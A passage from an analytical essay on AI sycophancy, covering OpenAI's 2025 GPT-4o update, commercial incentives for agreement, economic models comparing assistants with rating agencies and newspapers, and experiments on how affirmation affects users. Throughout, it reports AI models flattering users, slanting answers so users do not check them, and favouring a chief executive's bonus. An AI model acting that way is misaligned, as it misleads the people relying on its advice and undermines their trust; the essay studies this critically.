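HH reached all users on Friday 25 April. Users began complaining at once, and ChatGPT told one who had jokingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe" that the idea had potential. Late on Sunday, OpenAI changed the standing instructions that ChatGPT receives before every conversation. On Monday it began to restore the previous version of the model, which took about a day. OpenAI first explained, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". But the restored version was also sycophantic, as OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, acknowledged. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI kept it because it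 was better at maths, science and coding than its predecessor.

We can't tell how much of the flattery came from the thumbs-up data, because OpenAI changed several things at once. Still, its staff concluded that they had given too much weight to conversations users liked, as the theory of preference training would predict. The episode shows that users will punish flattery if it is blatant enough, but milder flattery might have passed the same tests and stayed.

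### How agreement can earn money

Training on user ratings can produce sycophancy without any commercial motive. A charity that trained its assistant on thumbs-up data would risk the same bias. Companies also have a financial reason to care what users like, since they earn more when users stay.

A satisfied subscriber renews, and a free user who keeps coming back may subscribe later. By April 2025, the share of users who returned each day or week had become an important measure at OpenAI, and HH did well on it. The company told the *Times* that it tracks return visits "because that shows ChatGPT is useful enough to come back to". That's a reasonable defence, since people do return to an assistant that gives them good advice, but the return rate alone doesn't show whether they came back for good advice or for flattery.

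Memory may increase both retention and sycophancy. An assistant that remembers a user's work and family is more useful to her, and she loses that benefit if she switches to a competitor. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested 14 models and found that placing a profile of the user just before her question raised inappropriate agreement by about 7 percentage points. OpenAI had said in 2025 that memory sometimes made sycophancy worse, but that it had no evidence of a broad effect. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) against OpenAI alleges that the memory feature draws users "further and further into engagement".

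Advertising makes long conversations valuable to the company even when the user never pays. It can't explain the GPT-4o episode, because ChatGPT carried no ads at the time, but it could matter more as advertising's share of OpenAI's revenue grows. In June 2026 New York's attorney general demanded documents from OpenAI about advertising, user engagement and sycophancy, according to Ynetnews' *IPO-bound OpenAI hit with new probe over ChatGPT safety practices*, which cites the *Wall Street Journal*. Those documents could show whether the company connected the three, though the demand is not a finding of wrongdoing.

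The clearest reported conflict between safety and growth involves competition. In August 2025 OpenAI made GPT-5 the default model. It was less validating than GPT-4o, and some users complained that it was cold. In October Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange". According to four employees, he wrote that OpenAI faced the greatest competitive pressure it had ever seen and that the safer version wasn't connecting with users. A linked memo set a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by year's end.

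That doesn't mean OpenAI decided to make ChatGPT sycophantic again. Users may have missed its warmth, and an assistant can be warm and still tell a baker that her oven is too small. OpenAI also retired GPT-4o in February 2026, despite protests from users who had become attached to it. But only 0.1% of users still chose it each day, about 100,000 people by Fortune's (2026) estimate, so losing some of them would have cost the company little.

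Several lawsuits allege that the sycophancy was intentional. Allan Brooks says that ChatGPT drew him into a mental health crisis. In a complaint on the Tech Justice Law Project's website (2025), he alleges that OpenAI designed it to be "addictive, deceptive and sycophantic". According to PPC Land, Florida's complaint describes sycophancy as a designed feature of GPT-4o and cites an analysis in which ChatGPT told users "yes" about ten times as often as "no". That ratio is weak evidence, because "yes" is the right answer to many questions.

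Eight more states sued OpenAI in October 2026 (Levy, 2026, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*). They allege that OpenAI engineered ChatGPT to be agreeable and engaging to build trust, and then abused that trust (*Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens*, 2026). OpenAI replied that it focuses on product safety and has built protections that many other AI products lack.

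OpenAI's own accounts and the *Times* investigation support the weaker charge that the company rewarded what users liked, heard from its testers that something was wrong, and went by the usage figures anyway. Neither describes anyone there who wanted ChatGPT to flatter people. Georgetown Law's *What Would It Take for AI Companies to Reduce AI Sycophancy Risks?* (2025) argues that reducing sycophancy may conflict with how a company makes money, and recommends that companies disclose whether they designed memory features for engagement and revenue or for safety and accuracy. Nearly all the evidence concerns OpenAI, so we know much less about how its competitors make these choices.

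### An incentive that remains when agreement earns nothing

*AI Sycophancy from Surprise-Based Verification* (Cheng and Reshidi, 2026) shows that a company could gain from sycophancy even if it stopped rewarding agreement altogether, because of the way users check answers.

In their model, a company advertises how reliable its assistant is, perhaps citing its results in mathematics. A user has a question about something else, and she doesn't know whether the assistant is less reliable there. She judges it by its answer and by any check she makes. The company wants her to believe that the assistant is as reliable as advertised, so that she keeps using it. The company chooses in advance how the assistant will turn its estimates into answers, and she knows this policy.

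Suppose the woman with the bakery expects to sell 900 loaves a day. The assistant's evidence points to 500 but is weak and deserves only 30% of the weight, so an honest estimate is 780. An assistant as good as advertised would have much stronger evidence, deserving 97% of the weight, and its answers would usually be further from what users expect. The weaker assistant can imitate it by exaggerating how far its estimate is from hers. More checking reduces the exaggeration but never removes it. With Cheng and Reshidi's formulas, the best answer for the company is 684 if she never checks, 757 if she checks a quarter of all answers, and 773 if she checks every one.

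People often don't check evenly, though, and may accept an answer they expected but look more closely at one that surprises them. A check tends to hurt the weaker assistant even if it is honest, because its estimates are usually further from the truth than those of an assistant as good as advertised. The company can avoid some checks by moving answers closer to what the user already believes, for example from 780 to 800. In one of Cheng and Reshidi's numerical examples, the chance of a check rises from zero for a completely expected answer towards a quarter for very surprising ones. The best policy is then sycophantic for about 85% of the assistant's estimates, and it exaggerates the rest.

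This kind of sycophancy favours what the user believes, which may differ from what she hopes. If the woman expected her bakery to fail, the same policy would make the assistant too pessimistic.

Under Cheng and Reshidi's model, sycophancy should also vary by topic. It disappears when the assistant is nearly as reliable as advertised, and fades when the assistant knows almost nothing, because answers close to the user's own view would then reveal its ignorance. Cheng and Reshidi cite a study in which AI models gave in to a user's wrong answer more often on international law than on elementary mathematics. That is consistent with their theory, but preference training could produce the same pattern, because raters probably find mistakes in law harder to spot.

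Cheng and Reshidi do not test their model on real users or companies. The model assumes that users know a company's reporting policy, which few do, and that the company knows how reliable its assistant is on every topic, which it may not. A company probably benefits from avoiding checks even without these assumptions, but the exact results depend on them. Cheng and Reshidi conclude that removing rewards for agreement from training "would not remove this incentive". But the incentive can change an assistant's answers only if something in its training responds to it, which could happen without anyone planning it. If a company trains its assistant to keep users coming back, and users leave after catching mistakes, the assistant may learn to give answers that users don't check.

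### How this differs from an analyst who caters

A rating analyst who caters to a bank knows which bank it is, how much business it brings and which grade it wants, so she can be lenient with that bank and strict with a smaller one. In Cheng and Reshidi's model, the AI company sets one policy for all users, and the assistant only needs to know what a user expects, which the user's question often reveals. Even a user on the free plan could get an answer that leans towards their own view.

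A rating agency that inflates a grade risks exposure if the bond defaults. But if users mostly check answers that surprise them, an AI assistant is less likely to be caught giving bad advice when it agrees with them. Concern for its reputation, which should discourage bad advice, then encourages bad advice that users already agree with.

A regulator who suspects an analyst of catering to clients can look for emails about a particular deal, or compare the grades given to large and small clients. With a trained assistant, there may be no decision about any particular user. The relevant decisions are about reward signals and launches, such as OpenAI's choice to release HH. Memory narrows this difference, because an assistant with months of stored conversations may have more information about its user than an analyst has about a bank.

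## Whether users choose affirmation, and what it does to them

A company gains from a sycophantic assistant only if users reward the sycophancy by coming back or paying. Researchers have tested whether users do this by having people talk to assistants that differ in how readily they agree. People often prefer the more agreeable assistant, but mainly when the other one agrees less than the assistants they are used to. The effects on users' judgement range from harmful to mildly helpful, depending on the subject and what the researchers compared.

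### How often assistants affirm

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, measured how often 11 AI models endorsed something a user had done or planned to do. On about 3,000 requests for personal advice, human advisers endorsed the action 39% of the time. The models' rate was 48% higher, which seems to mean percentage points, because the paper's charts show each model's difference from the human rate. The researchers also tested the models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. Readers had blamed the poster every time, but the models sided with the poster in 51% of the posts.

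The human rate on the Reddit posts is 0% only because the researchers chose posts with that verdict, so any disagreement with Reddit's readers counts as sycophancy, whatever its cause. On the advice questions, they counted only answers that clearly endorsed or rejected the action, which left 885 of 3,027 for a typical model. They found the same pattern when they included the other answers.

A fairer test is to give an assistant both sides of the same quarrel. Naveed and Fain (2026) did this with 1,591 quarrels in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*. In 25% of them, GPT-5.4-mini, with no special instructions, told both parties that they were not in the wrong. It still told both parties this in 19% when the researchers instructed it to put accuracy ahead of agreement, so nobody may have behaved badly in many of these quarrels.

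Assistants do not seem to be getting more sycophantic. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) sent the same 60 opening messages to 102 models from 17 companies. Each message described a decision and which way the user was leaning, and the researchers counted the arguments for and against that leaning in each reply. Every model gave more arguments for the leaning than against. But the share of supporting arguments has not risen since 2024. It fell by an estimated 0.24 percentage points a year, which is too small to distinguish from zero.

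This test covers only a model's first reply to a stranger. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that adding a user's profile increases inappropriate agreement, so a product that remembers its users could have become more sycophantic even if the underlying models hadn't.

Sycophancy in real conversations varies a lot by subject. In a passage from its 2026 study that Willison quotes on his blog, Anthropic reported sycophantic behaviour in 25% of Claude conversations about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality, and described these two subjects as exceptions.

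### Taking the user's side in a quarrel

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people to find out how such answers affected them. In the most realistic one, 800 people each recalled a quarrel from their life and discussed it with an assistant for eight rounds. The assistant took the user's side with some and the opposite side with the others.

On a seven-point scale, people whose assistant took their side rated themselves about one point more in the right and half a point less willing to apologise or make amends. The effects were larger in the other two experiments, where participants read one reply about an imagined quarrel. In letters to the other person in the quarrel, 75% of participants who had received criticism apologised or admitted fault, against 50% of those who had received approval. Neither a warmer tone nor telling participants that a human had written the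 reply changed the effects on judgement.

According to the study's preprint (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), one assistant in the live conversations was instructed to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable", and the other to treat them as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". Neither judged the quarrel on its merits. The difference between the two groups could therefore come from approval making people stubborn, from condemnation making them contrite, or from both.

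Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, ran an experiment with 1,099 people that compared a sycophantic assistant with a neutral one, which offered several perspectives without taking sides. A single conversation with the sycophantic assistant did not make people blame the other person more, or consider that person's view less, than a conversation with the neutral one did.

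That suggests much of the effect in the earlier study came from condemnation, but there is another possible explanation. Cheng and colleagues had left out a neutral assistant because people often took neutral replies as approval. If they are right, an assistant that avoids taking sides may leave a user as sure of herself as one that agrees with her.

### Which assistant people prefer

In the live conversations about quarrels, people rated the assistant that took their side about 9% higher for quality, trusted it more, and were 13% more willing to use it again. But the other assistant condemned their behaviour, which few people would enjoy.

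Ibrahim and colleagues asked 500 people to describe a personal situation and then talk briefly to three unlabelled assistants: a sycophantic one, a neutral one and one that challenged their views. When asked which they would most like to continue with, 54.6% chose the sycophantic assistant, compared with about 33% if they had chosen at random.

People who chose the sycophantic assistant were especially likely to say it understood them best and was the easiest to talk to. They were no more likely than the others to say their choice gave the most useful advice. Those who chose the challenging assistant were more likely to say it gave the most objective advice. Many people therefore seem to have chosen the sycophantic assistant because they wanted to feel understood, not because they mistook it for the best adviser.

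Each conversation lasted only three exchanges. The neutral assistant may also have seemed unusually cool, because the researchers used a second AI step to remove validating language from its replies. An assistant that was both warm and impartial might have done better.

None of these choices included an ordinary assistant, but Naveed and Fain's study did. They had 200 people discuss policy questions, such as whether a four-day working week should become standard, with one of four versions of GPT-5.4-mini. One version had no special instructions, one put accuracy first, one was mildly sycophantic, and one was strongly sycophantic.

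People were less satisfied with the accurate version than with the ordinary one (3.76 out of 5, compared with 4.41), and they also trusted it less. Neither sycophantic version earned significantly higher ratings than the ordinary one. But the accurate version was much more reliable in a separate test, in which a simulated user kept pressing for a wrong answer. It finished with 82% of its answers correct, compared with 60% for the ordinary version and 9% for the strongly sycophantic one.

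Conlon and Schwardmann found a similar limit when choices had real consequences. After each conversation, participants said whether they wanted the same chatbot for a later one, and the researchers carried out one of these choices for 1% of participants. About 65% wanted the same chatbot, but the share was 1.5 percentage points lower for a more sycophantic version. The evidence for that difference is weak, though people also found that version slightly less useful and enjoyable. They cared more about the model, preferring GPT-5.2 to the older GPT-4o by 5.6 points.

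Ordinary assistants may already agree about as much as users like, which would help explain why sycophancy has stopped rising. It would also mean that a company gains little by making its assistant more agreeable, but risks lower ratings by making it less so. Naveed and Fain can't say how much of the accurate version's lower rating came from disagreement itself, because that version may also have sounded colder.

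### Thirty decisions with money at stake

Conlon and Schwardmann mainly wanted to know whether assistants push people further in the direction they already lean. About 1,500 people each made ten decisions from a set of 30, most of them with real money at stake. In one, the participant had $3 and could send any part of it to a stranger. The stranger would receive double the amount sent, but the money had a 10% chance of being lost.

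Participants first said which way they were leaning, then decided either without help or after talking to an assistant for about three minutes. Those who talked to an assistant got either an ordinary one or one instructed to help them feel confident in their leaning.

The ordinary assistant slanted its advice, with 62% of its arguments supporting the user's leaning, but it still brought people who leaned in opposite directions closer together. Without an assistant, the two groups' average choices were 1.03 standard deviations apart. After a conversation, the gap was 0.22 standard deviations smaller, a reduction of about a fifth. Of 249 researchers asked to predict the result, 82% had expected the gap to grow.

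The likely explanation is that slanted advice still contains information. A participant who wants to send most of her $3 may have overlooked the chance of losing it, and a reply that gives three arguments for sending the money and two against may well mention that risk. She can also allow for the slant. If she expects four supporting arguments out of five whatever she proposes, getting only three is a mild warning against her plan.

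Two results fit this explanation. People who had talked to the ordinary assistant made smaller errors on decisions with a correct answer. People who used AI at least weekly, who should know best how it behaves, moved closer together than less frequent users did.

The more sycophantic version raised the share of supporting arguments to 77%. The gap was then only 0.03 standard deviations smaller than without an assistant, which is indistinguishable from no effect. The extra sycophancy therefore cancelled the narrowing but did not widen the gap.

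Most of the 30 decisions have no correct answer, so a narrower gap isn't necessarily an improvement. An assistant could also narrow the gap by nudging everyone towards the same view of how generous to be.

### Why the results differ

| Study | What it compared | Subject | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues, live conversations | An assistant that approved with one that condemned | The participant's own quarrel | Approval left people surer of themselves and less willing to make amends |
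| Ibrahim and colleagues, extra experiment | A sycophantic assistant with a neutral one | Quarrels | No more blame for the other person |
| Naveed and Fain | An ordinary assistant with three instructed versions | Policy questions | No difference in how often people changed their opinions |
| Conlon and Schwardmann | An ordinary or more sycophantic assistant with none | Mostly economic decisions | The ordinary one narrowed disagreement; the other had no clear effect |

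Whether an assistant leaves someone better informed probably depends most on whom the user would otherwise have asked. Even a slanted assistant may tell the woman planning a bakery something useful if she would otherwise have asked nobody, but it may leave her worse informed than a blunt friend who runs a café would have. Conlon and Schwardmann's result applies to the first situation. Cheng and colleagues' study is closer to the second, though few friends are as harsh as its critical assistant.

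The subject matters too, because an assistant may be better informed than its user about tax or probability, but its only information about her quarrel comes from her. She also has more pride at stake in a quarrel. Conlon and Schwardmann found no sign that the narrowing was weaker in decisions with a moral side, but those decisions involved sending money to a stranger, which is very different from apologising to a sister.

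Researchers also get larger effects when they instruct an assistant to be sycophantic. According to Tech Policy Press' *What Research Says About AI Sycophancy*, Steve Rathje and colleagues had people discuss political topics such as gun control with an ordinary chatbot, one that validated their views or one that challenged them. In *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, they report that brief conversations with the validating chatbot made people more extreme in their views and more certain of them. Conlon and Schwardmann write in their summary of the study that the ordinary chatbot had no effect.

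That doesn't make Cheng and colleagues' result artificial, since they checked that their approving assistant endorsed users' actions about as often as commercial models did. But ordinary assistants vary their answers, while one instructed always to approve will do so even in the worst cases.

### Whether users notice

Users can discount sycophancy only if they recognise it. In the experiments on quarrels, people often described the approving assistant as "objective" or "fair", and they mentioned objectivity about as often as people whose assistant had criticised them did. Rathje and colleagues found a stronger version of this mistake, in which participants saw chatbots that validated their political views as unbiased and those that disagreed as highly biased.

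People noticed sycophancy more when they could compare an AI with a person. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants decided on a donation after talking to an AI, talking to another person or getting no advice. They judged the AI more sycophantic than the human adviser but also more rational and trustworthy, so recognising sycophancy didn't stop them from trusting it. Donations were about the same in all three groups, so this trust apparently didn't affect what they gave.

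Some users test AI assistants for sycophancy themselves. In *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026) studied 3,600 Reddit posts and about 140,000 comments from the second half of 2025. One user proposed deliberately weak business ideas to ChatGPT and found that it supported them all. Others pretended to be someone else or asked another company's assistant the same question.

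Noshin and colleagues found these posts by searching for terms related to sycophancy, so the posts can't show how many users notice it. The tests also take effort, and users must already be somewhat suspicious to try them. The woman with the bakery could present her plan as a competitor's and ask what is wrong with it, but she would probably do so only if she already doubted the praise.

Rathje and colleagues found that one-sided facts made people's views more extreme, while validation made the conversations enjoyable. Conlon and Schwardmann likewise found that an assistant's choice of arguments predicted people's decisions better than its flattery did. If validation can be separated from one-sided facts, an assistant could keep much of the warmth users like while giving them a balanced set of facts.

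### Weeks of use and vulnerable users

A single conversation can't show what happens when people confide in an assistant for months. Ibrahim and colleagues followed 1,364 people for three weeks. Most had four conversations a week with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging assistant, and the rest had none. The conversations were about doubtful choices, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep, where uncritical approval could do harm.

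By the end of the study, people with the sycophantic assistant were nearly as inclined to take personal problems to it as to friends and family. Their preference for friends and family was 0.37 points smaller, on a seven-point scale, than that of people with the neutral assistant. They were also slightly less satisfied with their real-life social interactions (5.51 against 5.70), though they spent no less time with other people.

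These effects are small, and the measure of social satisfaction was exploratory. The sycophantic assistant didn't make people more certain of their views, or less willing to admit they might be wrong, than the neutral one did. Three weeks is too short to tell whether the effects would grow or fade.

Some theorists expect long use to have much worse effects. United Nations University's *The Echo Chamber in Your Pocket* describes a mathematical model in which a user suggests an idea, the assistant affirms it, and the user returns with a bolder version. Her confidence rises each time until she is almost certain of something false.

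A simplified calculation shows how this could happen. Suppose she gives her idea a 10% chance of being right and believes that the assistant agrees with 95% of true ideas and 50% of false ones. Each time it agrees, she multiplies the odds by 0.95/0.50, or 1.9. After five agreeing replies she is 73% confident, and after ten she is 99% confident. If she knew that the assistant agreed with 90% of false ideas, ten agreeing replies would raise her confidence only to 16%.

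According to the university's account, the spiral is guaranteed no matter how sceptical the user is at first. In the simplified calculation, though, understanding the assistant protects her much more than doubting her own idea. She also mistakenly treats each reply as fresh evidence, when the assistant may just be repeating itself.

Hill and Valentino-DeVries report nearly 50 cases of mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of the people were hospitalised and three died. OpenAI estimated in 2025 that 0.07% of its users, or about 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and that another 0.15% showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. Neither estimate shows that ChatGPT was the cause, since any product with hundreds of millions of users will have many who are ill.

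The same problem affects a month-long study of 981 people by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes on average, but people who are already lonely or distressed may use ChatGPT more.

Affirmation may help some of the same people. Noshin and colleagues found that users dealing with trauma, mental illness or isolation often sought affirming replies for emotional support, and argue that removing sycophancy entirely could be a mistake. Their evidence is what users wrote about themselves, which shows these users valued the support but not that it left them better off.

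### The withdrawal of GPT-4o

The protests over GPT-4o began in August 2025, when OpenAI released GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o. OpenAI then brought it back for paying subscribers, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026).

Some of the protesters were not asking for flattery. OpenAI (2026) reported that some subscribers preferred GPT-4o's style and needed more time to move tasks such as creative work to another model. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* adds that for some people the loss was mainly professional, because the change disrupted how they worked.

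When OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o again in February 2026, more than 21,000 people signed a petition to save it, according to Small (2026). Small also mentions a woman in tears over the "death" of her AI husband, Barry. Some users built their own versions of the model (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*).

Only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day, but this figure understates its appeal because OpenAI had restored the model just for subscribers. If one user in twenty was a subscriber, for example, 0.1% of all users would be 2% of those who could choose it. Many people also never change a default setting, and by then users had newer alternatives. OpenAI said GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 had addressed most of the complaints, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI sparks fresh fury by retiring GPT-4o model again*. Still, most users evidently accepted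 a replacement, while a small group was intensely loyal.

### What users do with their time and money

Nearly all the experiments measured what people said they liked or intended to do. The best evidence of what they actually do is still OpenAI's test of the flattering GPT-4o update, whose users came back more often. But OpenAI hasn't said how much more often, and the update's other changes could also have brought people back.

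The experiments also recorded some behaviour. In Naveed and Fain's study, conversations with the sycophantic versions were no longer than those with the accurate one. In the three-week study, about 16% of people with an assistant missed at least one of their 12 conversations, and the rate did not differ significantly between the sycophantic, neutral and challenging assistants. However, the researchers paid participants to finish, which probably kept many from losing interest and dropping out.

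There is even less evidence about spending. None of these studies measured whether people pay more for a sycophantic assistant or cancel their subscriptions when an assistant becomes less agreeable. The protests over GPT-4o came partly from subscribers, but OpenAI has not said how many of them cancelled. The company could test whether sycophancy affects renewals by randomly assigning subscribers to more or less sycophantic versions.

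## Where the comparison with rating agencies holds and where it fails

When a bakery owner pays for an AI assistant and asks it about her business, she pays for the judgement, is its subject and reads it. No one has all three roles in an issuer-paid rating. The table compares her position with five other ways of paying for a judgement.

| Arrangement | Payer | Subject | Reader | Who loses if the answer is wrong | Public? | Can outcomes score it? |
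|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Issuer-paid rating | Issuer | The issuer's debt | Investors | Investors and their clients | Yes | Yes, over several years |
| Investor-paid rating | Subscribing investors | An issuer's debt | The same investors | The same investors and their clients | No | Yes, if outsiders can get old ratings |
| Private letter rating | Issuer or investor | The issuer's debt | Selected investors and their regulators | The insurer and its policyholders | No | Yes, from insurers' records |
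| Consumer AI subscription | User | Often the user or her plan | User | User, and people her decision affects | No | Sometimes |
| AI funded by advertising | Advertisers | The user's plan, or things she might buy | User | User, and people her decision affects | No | Sometimes |
| AI bought by an employer | Employer | The firm's projects, or an employee's work | Employee or manager | The firm's owners, staff and customers | No | Often, if the firm tracks results |

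The consumer subscription is closer to the second and third rows than to the first. The person who relies on the answer pays for it, and outsiders never see it, so they can't easily notice a bias. Egan-Jones's apparent optimism about bonds its subscribers held is therefore a better warning for AI companies than S&P's treatment of issuers. Making the reader pay, a popular remedy for ratings, wouldn't help subscribers because they already pay.

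Subscriptions lack two features that made issuer payment dangerous. An issuer typically pays only if it likes the grade enough to publish it, while a subscriber pays the same monthly fee whatever the assistant tells her. A bank with five deals to place also has leverage over an agency that one subscriber among 100 million doesn't have over OpenAI. Users put pressure on the company only collectively, through the user ratings it trains on and the share of people who come back.

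In AI, a close match to issuer payment is developers paying firms to test their models, rather than users paying for assistants. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) compares evaluators that depend on developers for revenue with the rating agencies before 2008. The developer pays for the evaluation and is also its subject, while the public reads the results.

### When the user is also the subject

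The best objection to comparing the subscriber to an investor is that she may want a good grade as much as an issuer does. On this view, she pays for her own rating as an issuer does, and the only difference is that she is also the one harmed by an inflated grade.

That is partly right. But an issuer profits when other people believe its rating, while the woman with the bakery bears the loss herself if the praise is wrong. She therefore also has an interest in the truth, but she enjoys the praise now and wouldn't feel the loss for months.

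A randomised trial of financial advice suggests how these two interests can diverge. In *Financial Advice and Investor Beliefs*, Schoar and Sun (2025) showed retail investors advice that favoured either passive investing, with diversification and low fees, or active investing, such as picking stocks. People rated the advice higher when it matched what they already believed, but they moved their beliefs towards it either way. Unwelcome advice could therefore be useful and still get a poor rating, and an AI assistant trained on ratings would learn to give less of it. Less financially literate people were strongly influenced by both kinds of advice, so being open to persuasion isn't a safeguard either.

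The objection is strongest when the user wants the answer to show to somebody else. If the woman shows her bank the assistant's praise for her plan, the bank becomes the reader and she is in an issuer's position. She can also, with little effort, ask several times and show the bank only the most favourable answer. If the assistant's verdicts vary between attempts with standard deviation s, the best of ten is too favourable by about 1.5s on average, compared with 0.85s for the best of three. A loan officer who knows how easy this is should give the praise no weight.

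### Outcomes, experiments and legal rewards

Defaults eventually expose a lenient agency because they are recorded events that researchers can count. The effects of an assistant's advice are harder to trace. If the bakery fails, the cause may be the rent, the bread or the assistant's advice. If the assistant talks her out of opening it, nobody learns what would have happened. For a question such as whether to apologise to a sister, people may not agree on what counts as a good outcome. In the inequality from the catering model, the chance of exposure for such advice is close to zero, so concern for reputation does little to keep it honest.

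But experiments are much easier with AI. Economists can't have S&P rate the same bond once for a large client and once for a small one, so they had to rely on historical accidents. Anyone with access to an AI model can ask it the same question thousands of times and change only what the user hopes to hear. Suppose it endorses plans 50% of the time in 10,000 neutral questions, and 53% of the time in 10,000 questions where the user sounds excited. The margin of error on that difference is about 1.4 points, so the testers would find the bias without waiting to see how any of the plans turned out.

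This kind of test shows whether the user's hopes changed the answer, but not which answer was right. An assistant that gave everyone the same bad advice would pass. The result also applies only to the version tested.

Because millions of people use the same model, an AI company can correct a bias for all of them at once, whereas a rating agency would have to change the habits of many analysts and committees. Mistakes spread just as widely, though, as happened with the GPT-4o update. One analyst's strictness may offset another's leniency, but a bias in the model affects every user who asks the relevant kind of question.

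The other large difference is that flattery has no legal value to an ordinary user. A high rating can let an insurer hold less capital even if the rating is doubtful, but no rule rewards the woman for being told that her bakery will succeed. Taking ratings out of regulations therefore has no counterpart for AI assistants. The difference is also encouraging, because a user who discovers she is being flattered has less reason than the insurer to keep paying for it.

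### When the boss has a bonus at stake

When an employer buys an assistant, the people who use it may have different interests from the firm's. A manager may gain from a slanted answer that the firm paid for, much as a fund manager can gain from buying a doubtful bond with other people's money.

*Loyalty Capture* (So and Imas, 2026) tested this with eight AI models and a fictional company whose chief executive would receive a $250,000 bonus if operating income reached $9.8 million. The models had to recommend how much to spend on projects such as a $75,000 research programme. Cutting the programme would raise income now but reduce future sales. Some models were told they reported to the chief executive, others to the board or an outside auditor, and all were told to be objective.

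When projected income fell just short of the target, models reporting to the chief executive recommended cutting an extra 8.1% of the budget. Models reporting to the auditor recommended cutting an extra 4.3%, so the reporting line accounts for about 4 points. The statistical evidence for that gap is fairly weak, but a follow-up makes it more convincing. With the model still reporting to the chief executive, the extra cut was 12.2% if the bonus was the chief executive's and 4.2% if it was another executive's. Equipment purchases, which didn't affect the bonus, showed no such pattern.

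The effect is modest, and three of the eight models, all of them now old, didn't respond significantly to the chief executive's bonus. But the effect appeared without anyone asking for a favour. A firm that pays for honest advice could therefore get advice that suits whichever manager the assistant answers to, at shareholders' expense.

### News slanted towards readers' beliefs

Newspapers may be a closer comparison than rating agencies, because readers pay for them and may like to have their opinions confirmed. In *The Market for News*, Mullainathan and Shleifer (2005) model readers who enjoy confirmation but dislike slant for its own sake. The newspaper that suits them best prints a weighted average:

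report = (c × readers' belief + a × facts) / (c + a),

where c is how much they value confirmation and a is how much they dislike slant. If the economy grew by 1%, readers believe it grew by 3%, and a is three times c, the paper reports 1.5%.

When all readers share the same belief, a second newspaper lowers the price but doesn't change the slant. Both papers report growth of 1.5%, because that is what readers like best. When beliefs differ, competition can make the slant worse. Suppose growth was zero and readers' beliefs range evenly from −2% to 2%. A single paper aims for the middle and reports zero. Two rivals report −0.75% and 0.75%, each leaning towards a belief more extreme than any of its readers hold, because papers that differ more don't have to compete as hard on price.

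In Mullainathan and Shleifer's model, newspapers slant their stories by leaving facts out. Newspapers on opposite sides leave out different facts, so someone who reads both can piece together the whole story. AI users can't count on this, because an assistant can lean a different way for each user, whereas a newspaper prints the same story for everyone. If the woman describes her bakery to two assistants in the same hopeful words, both may lean towards her hopes, and comparing their answers will teach her little.

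The version of the model with shared beliefs fits AI fairly well so far. Competition hasn't stopped assistants from leaning towards their users, and Conlon and Schwardmann found little evidence that market forces are making this more harmful. In this model the reader gets the slant she likes, so it is hard to say she is harmed while she reads. The harm comes when she acts without the facts that were left out, and some of it may fall on other people.

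### Agreeing in order to look reliable

Readers who want only the truth can also end up with slanted answers. *Media Bias and Reputation* (Gentzkow and Shapiro, 2006) models a reader who doesn't know how good a source is and judges it partly by whether its reports sound plausible.

Suppose a user thinks there is an 80% chance that her plan is legal. A perfect source would answer "legal" in 80% of such cases, and a source that is right only 70% of the time would answer "legal" in 62% (0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3). If she initially thinks the source is equally likely to be either kind, hearing "legal" raises the chance that it is the perfect one to 56%, and hearing "illegal" lowers it to 34%. Her reasoning is correct, but it gives the weaker source a motive to say "legal" when its evidence suggests the plan is illegal.

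The resulting bias can leave everyone worse off, including the sources. Gentzkow and Shapiro predict less bias where readers get independent evidence of the truth. They also find that competition between separately owned outlets can reduce bias, since a rival's report may expose an error. Their conclusion is more optimistic than Mullainathan and Shleifer's because the readers in Gentzkow and Shapiro's model dislike being misled.

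The argument works best for yes-or-no questions. Cheng and Reshidi point out that it reverses when the answer is a number, because a bold estimate then looks more expert than a cautious one.

### Free advice and the seller's commission

An assistant funded by advertisers has more in common with a financial adviser who charges customers nothing and takes a commission from the fund he recommends. Inderst and Ottaviani (2011), in *How (not) to pay for advice*, explain why customers accept this. Suppose an adviser can either charge $150 for unbiased advice or charge nothing and earn a commission on a fund that costs the customer an extra $500. A naive customer assumes he will recommend the fund only if it suits her. She thinks there is a 20% chance that it will, so she expects the free advice to cost her $100 on average. In fact the commission leads him to recommend the fund 60% of the time,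 so the advice costs her $300 on average. A wary customer would foresee this and pay the $150.

Many customers are apparently not wary. Inderst and Ottaviani cite a survey of about 6,000 recent buyers of financial products in Europe, more than half of whom thought advisers were completely independent. In their model, competition protects naive customers because firms have to offer them better terms, but no firm gains much by educating them. Banning commissions also protects them, but advisers may then stop finding out which customers a specialised product would suit. That risk is probably smaller for AI, since looking into one more customer's circumstances takes an assistant very little effort.

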